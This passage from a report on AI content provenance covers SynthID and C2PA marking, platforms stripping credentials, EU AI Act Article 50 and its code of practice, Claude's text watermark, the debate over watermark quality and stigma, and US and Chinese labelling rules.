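Other companies have begun to use the same watermark. OpenAI added SynthID to its images in May 2026 and to its audio that July (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). Nvidia, ElevenLabs and the Korean company Kakao have also adopted it (InfoQ, 2026). According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, Apple will adopt it soon, and DeepMind is opening to everyone a detector it first offered to journalists and media professionals. One detector can therefore recognise output from several rival companies, which is close to what 6(g) means by "interoperable", but it cannot recognise output from generators that don't use SynthID.

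Less public data exists on how often watermarks survive in images than in text. According to OpenAI's help page, its watermarks should withstand light edits and, depending on the type of content, cropping or screenshots, but heavy cropping or compression can make them undetectable. The page gives no success rates for images. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, removed the watermarks from five images made with Google's Gemini, and the chatbot still identified all five as AI-generated. However, NewsGuard presumably removed the visible logo and left the hidden signal in place, and five images is a very small sample.

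C2PA's deployment guidance warns that people can also spoof watermarks, for instance by putting an AI mark on a genuine photograph. A correctly applied mark can still mislead, because a real photograph that someone asks ChatGPT to brighten may carry OpenAI's signals. The signals do not show how much OpenAI's tools changed, so its help page describes a positive result only as evidence that the tools processed the content.

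### From the generator to the screen

C2PA and watermarking work only if the generator marks its output. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance programme, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. The 54 products include tools that check credentials as well as products that attach them, so the number of conforming generators is lower. But the count leaves out companies that use the standard without certification.

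Membership of the coalition does not guarantee that a company marks its output, either. Indicator's March 2026 audit found that Meta, which sits on the steering committee, did not seem to be attaching Content Credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai generator. OpenAI does not mark output from some older models in its service for developers because it plans to retire those models soon. People who want to deceive can also choose a generator that does not mark its output.

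Platforms remove many of the provenance marks that files carry. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes how the newspaper generated a video with Sora, OpenAI's since-discontinued video app, confirmed that the file carried a Content Credential, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight stripped the credential. Only YouTube showed viewers a notice, which read "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI and appeared in a description that they had to click to open.

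Indicator's two audits, described above, measured labels, but a platform can read the credential when a file arrives, add its own AI label and then discard the credential. The viewer then learns that AI had a part in the picture, but cannot find out which tool made it or what changed. Some platforms do not show a label at all. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator in October 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

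In that first audit, Pinterest did best, labelling 55% of AI images, while TikTok labelled only output from its own tool. By March, results still depended on how the tester had made the item and which device uploaded it. TikTok now says it has labelled over 3 billion items as AI-generated, using credentials, watermarks and creators' own declarations. A success rate can't be calculated from that figure because the total amount of AI content posted there is unknown.

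### Privacy

The human rights group WITNESS objects that credentials could expose journalists and their sources. A record of the time, place and device makes a video of police violence more convincing as evidence, but may also lead the police to the person who filmed it.

C2PA responds that credentials are optional and need not identify anyone. Its explainer describes a human rights defender who films police violence at a protest. The defender sends the footage to an organisation, which checks the credential, removes the details that identify the defender, and passes on a version that can still be verified. This works if the defender has a safe way to send the original and knows what the camera has recorded. Someone who posts straight from a phone may have neither a safe channel nor that knowledge.

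Credentials may also become less optional in practice if audiences come to expect them. According to the explainer, C2PA does not intend a two-tier system in which people trust files less for lacking a credential. Yet its deployment guidance tells readers to "treat content with missing or invalid Content Credentials cautiously". That advice would apply to a photo whose credential the photographer had removed for safety.

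Some of the privacy safeguards also weaken security. The standard lets a camera leave location data outside the part of the file that the hash protects, so that people can delete it later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone does this. Golaszewski and colleagues inserted a false location into one of its pictures, and a conforming tool displayed it without warning. Revocation checks were also made optional for privacy, because an online check can tell the certificate's issuer that someone is examining it. The researchers argue that extra signatures for deletions and downloadable lists of revoked certificates would avoid both trade-offs.

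### Why engineers combine the two

NIST argues for using watermarks and signed metadata together because watermarks survive better and signed metadata holds more detail. OpenAI now puts both on its images for the same reason.

The simplest way to combine the two marks is to apply each separately and hope that one survives. C2PA also describes a closer combination, called a durable Content Credential, in which the watermark carries an identifier that leads to a copy of the credential in an online store. If the editing program had done this with the picture of the flooded street, a reader could have taken the shrunken copy from the social network, read the identifier and retrieved the full record, including the AI edit. If there is no watermark, software can search the store using a fingerprint computed from the picture. Fingerprints find near matches as well as exact ones, so C2PA recommends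 that a person review the result.

Having two marks also helps when they conflict. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* notes that if the watermark points to an AI generator but the signed history lists a camera, a reviewer has a concrete reason to investigate. In a case like the Nikon forgery, a surviving watermark from the generator would have contradicted the camera's signature.

Using a watermark to look up a C2PA record requires somebody to store the record and keep it available for years. C2PA does not run a central store, and the operators of separate stores set their own privacy rules. In September 2025, C2PA members were still discussing how software should find the right store for a given watermark.

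## Article 50 of the EU AI Act: marking made compulsory

On 13 March 2024, eight days before the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, the European Parliament approved the European Union's AI Act. Article 50 of the Act has much the same aim as paragraph 6(g) of the resolution, but it is binding law and carries fines. Article 50(2) calls for technical solutions that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", and three of those four adjectives also appear in 6(g). The EU's negotiators had finished their text before the UN draft of 11 March appeared, so they did not take the shared wording from the resolution, and there is no evidence that the resolution's wording came from the Act.

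The Act entered into force in August 2024, but Article 50 has applied only since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

### Who has to do what

Article 50(2) requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to ensure that synthetic audio, images, video and text are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The mark does not have to be visible. Article 50(4) requires deployers, who use AI systems professionally, to give a notice that people can see or hear. If a political consultancy makes a fake video of a mayor, the company behind the video generator must have marked the file, and the consultancy must tell viewers that the video is artificial. A private person who posts the same video for fun is not a deployer and has no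 duty to label it.

Providers need not mark the output of tools that only assist with standard editing or that leave the user's material substantially unchanged. The Commission's guidelines exempt routine spelling and grammar corrections, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*. Neither duty applies to uses that the law authorises for fighting crime.

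Deployers have to disclose deepfakes, but the guidelines exclude anything plainly unreal. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the test is whether a reasonable viewer might take the content for something that could exist. A deployer would therefore have to label an invented flood in Brussels but not a dragon over the city. For obviously artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer can disclose the deepfake in a way that does not spoil the work.

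The rule on text is narrower. According to another law firm, Barnes & Thornburg, it covers only published text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and no label is needed if someone with legal responsibility for the publication has genuinely reviewed the text. A newspaper can print an AI-written report on a council meeting without a label if its editor has checked it. The duty falls mainly on sites that publish AI text unchecked, which are probably the least likely to comply.

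Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies and EU institutions. The guidelines are non-binding, as the law firm William Fry points out, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what Article 50 means.

An amending law, the AI Omnibus, gave providers of systems launched before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, according to Addleshaw Goddard. The extension covered only Article 50(2), so deployers had to label deepfakes from August even if they used an older system. The extension has now expired, and the marking duty applies to both old and new systems.

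### The code of practice

Article 50 does not specify how a provider should mark its output, so the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice and published the final version on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary. Both the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code an adequate way to comply. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and convince national authorities, case by case, that their own methods are good enough, which the Commission presents as a reason to sign.

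Under the code's section for providers, most content should carry at least two layers of marking because, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains, no single technique meets the Act's requirements. One layer is digitally signed and time-stamped metadata, and the other is an imperceptible watermark. The code doesn't specify a standard for the metadata, but IPTC (2026) says that only C2PA meets the criteria. Providers may also keep fingerprints or logs of their systems' output, which the first draft would have required "where necessary".

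The watermark requirement also changed, which may matter more. The second draft required audio, images and video to carry a watermark that anyone could read. In the final code, such a watermark is only one of several ways to make marks interoperable, according to Freshfields. A provider can therefore comply with a watermark that only its own detector recognises, so a person who finds a picture of unknown origin may have to try one company's detector after another.

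By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the one for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The deployers include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and a number of small news sites and advertising agencies.

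Adobe, Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, DeepSeek, Midjourney, TikTok and xAI are not on the list. Only six of the sixteen companies that made the White House commitments are on it. Adobe, Amazon and TikTok sit on C2PA's steering committee, so an objection to marking itself probably does not explain their absence. They may prefer to show compliance in their own way.

### How Anthropic marks Claude's text

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, signed the code in July 2026 and announced its plans in August. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that all text from supported models carries a watermark, including text that customers get through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Files such as PNG and JPEG images get Content Credentials where the product can create files. The company started with models launched on or after 2 August and has since added older ones, back to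 Claude Opus 3. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the marks apply worldwide because the company has no durable way yet to limit them to one region. A user in Brazil therefore gets marked text because of a European law.

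The watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind and described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). The simple scheme in the previous section makes the model more likely to choose certain words, while SynthID-Text chooses each word through a small tournament.

A model completing Anthropic's example, "The weather today was cold and...", might give "grey" a 60% chance and "overcast" 40%. The system draws two candidates with those probabilities, possibly the same word twice. It uses the secret key and the last few words of the text to score each possible word 0 or 1. It then picks the candidate with the higher score, or chooses at random if they tie.

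- If "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" 0, "grey" wins unless both draws are "overcast". That happens 16% of the time, so the chance of "grey" is 84%.
- If the scores are the other way round, "grey" wins only when both draws are "grey", a chance of 36%.
- If the scores are equal, the chance of "grey" stays at 60%.

The first two cases each come up a quarter of the time and the third half the time. The average chance of "grey" is therefore (84 + 36 + 60 + 60)/4 = 60%, the same as without a watermark. But the winning word has a score of 1 in 62% of cases, against 50% in unmarked text, and someone with the key can measure that difference over a long passage. More rounds add evidence, and Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 per word. Like the simple scheme, the tournament cannot mark the text where only one word will do.

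Anyone can use a free tool to check a file for Claude's Content Credentials. The text detector is still in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations, and to some businesses that must check their own output.

### Whether the watermark harms the writing

The plan angered some of Claude's users. In *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, Gruber (2026) argued that a writing tool should not give up any clarity or quality to hide clues about where the text came from. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who proposed an early watermark of this family at OpenAI in 2022, thinks Gruber misunderstands how language models write. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, he explains that a chatbot's answer is already a random pick from an enormous number of about equally good answers. The watermark changes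 the source of that randomness, so there is no better original answer for it to spoil.

The arithmetic above shows that Aaronson is right about this family of watermarks. Gruber's objection is more convincing against the simple scheme, which does change the odds. SynthID-Text also has a stronger setting that makes the mark easier to detect but lowers quality somewhat.

There is also good evidence from live use. Google sent a random share of Gemini's traffic to a watermarked model, and Dathathri and colleagues compared users' ratings of about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall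 quality.

Google ran these tests on its own models, and thumbs-up ratings are a crude measure of prose style. Anthropic reports that it saw no effect in its own tests, but its announcement gives no figures. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude is watermarking every response*, the watermark slightly affects the quality of Claude's writing. Dathathri and colleagues found that the watermark makes a model's answers to the same question somewhat less varied.

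### What a positive result says about the writer

The objection about stigma is harder to answer. *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*, an article in Monash University's magazine Monash Lens, gives the example of a non-native English-speaking researcher who asks Claude to put hard-won ideas into fluent English. The researcher's paper will carry the same watermark as a list of stale productivity tips that Claude wrote entirely. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises a similar worry about press releases that people draft themselves and then have Claude translate or tidy up.

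Anthropic's explanation of the method suggests that the burden will be uneven, because the watermark can only be in words that Claude chose. A native speaker who asks Claude to correct punctuation gets back an almost unmarked text, while someone who writes in Portuguese and has Claude translate gets a fully marked one, even though all the ideas are their own.

*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) reports three online experiments in which participants judged write-ups by mock freelance writers. When participants suspected a writer of using AI, they rated the writing lower and were less inclined to hire the writer. The watermark could make such suspicions more accurate, which would protect people who write without AI, but an employer can't use it to determine how much of the work an applicant did.

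Daniel Susser, a philosopher at Cornell University, made a related point to Kaur in *What does it mean to put a ‘watermark’ on AI text?*: the detector gives statistical evidence that somebody has to interpret, not a yes or no. Susser thinks watermarks may be more useful for estimating how much AI text is in circulation, much as cities test wastewater for Covid-19 without finding out who is ill. In *Watermarks are not the solution*, Earp and three colleagues (2026) argue that even perfect detection would be a poor measure of a person's intellectual contribution.

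Edwards (2026), a specialist in internet law, replies in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think* that the fault lies with what people assume about a watermark, since Anthropic says openly that a positive result means only that Claude may have processed the text. This is fair to Anthropic but doesn't help the researcher much. The exception for standard editing doesn't help much either because, as Edwards notes, it allows providers to leave lightly edited text unmarked but doesn't forbid them to mark it.

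The developer Guillaume Meyer soon released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark. Aaronson lists simpler methods, such as translating the text into French and back. The watermark will therefore mostly catch people who see no reason to hide their use of AI. Edwards thinks that Meyer has not broken the AI Act, because Article 50(2) binds only providers, and that Anthropic has not either, because the Act requires robustness only as far as is technically feasible.

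### Whether labels help people recognise manipulation

Article 50 and paragraph 6(g) share the premise that marks help people recognise manipulated content. A hidden mark helps only after someone turns it into a notice, so experiments on visible labels are the most relevant.

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi ran two experiments with 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Participants tended to assume that AI had written the whole item without supervision, but they did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false". In another study, 1,970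 people read the same news article, and those who saw a statement disclosing AI use judged the article more harshly, whatever the race or gender of the supposed author.

These labels therefore lower belief without helping people tell true from false. That is acceptable if they are only meant to show how something was made, which is all Article 50 requires. But paragraph 6(g) of the resolution also mentions identifying "information manipulation", and the labels are poorly suited to that because they reduce belief in an accurate AI-written flood warning as much as in a hoax.

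Labels may also affect how people judge unlabeled content. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues tested this in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), using warnings that fact-checkers disputed a headline. Among 5,271 participants, warnings on some false headlines modestly reduced belief in them, but people who saw the warnings rated the other headlines as more accurate than a control group did. A second experiment, with 1,568 people, found the same pattern in what they would consider sharing. An AI label is a weaker signal than a fact-checker's warning, so the effect may be smaller for AI labels. It is still a concern when many AI images are unlabeled. Indicator's March 2026 audit found no label on most AI images on Instagram, and those images could have gained credibility from the labels on the few others.

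Pennycook and colleagues also found that when they marked some true headlines as verified, the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, because readers no longer took a missing mark as a sign that someone had checked the headline. This favours the broader approach of 6(g), which covers the origins of authentic content too, while Article 50 covers only what AI has made or changed. However, a provenance record is weaker than a fact-checker's verification, since it covers a picture's origin but not the accuracy of its caption.

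### China and California

China relies more on visible labels than the EU does. Its *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies that offer AI services must put a visible or audible label on types of output that could mislead people, such as cloned voices and realistic faces, and must add a hidden mark to the file's metadata. Social platforms must check for that mark and tell users whether a post is, may be, or is suspected to be AI-generated. The measures also ban maliciously removing labels or supplying tools to do so, so a program like Meyer's would be riskier to publish there.

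California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026, as has Article 50. It requires developers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and offer the public a free detection tool. Unlike Article 50, the Act does not cover text, such as a student's AI-written essay, although Edwards says it does. Aaronson regrets the omission.

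From 2027, the California law also requires large platforms not to strip provenance data from what users upload, as far as technically feasible. Article 50 places no such duty on platforms, although they often delete credentials, which is one of the main reasons marks don't reach viewers. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones sold in California must let users attach provenance data to what they record, which extends the law to authentic content.
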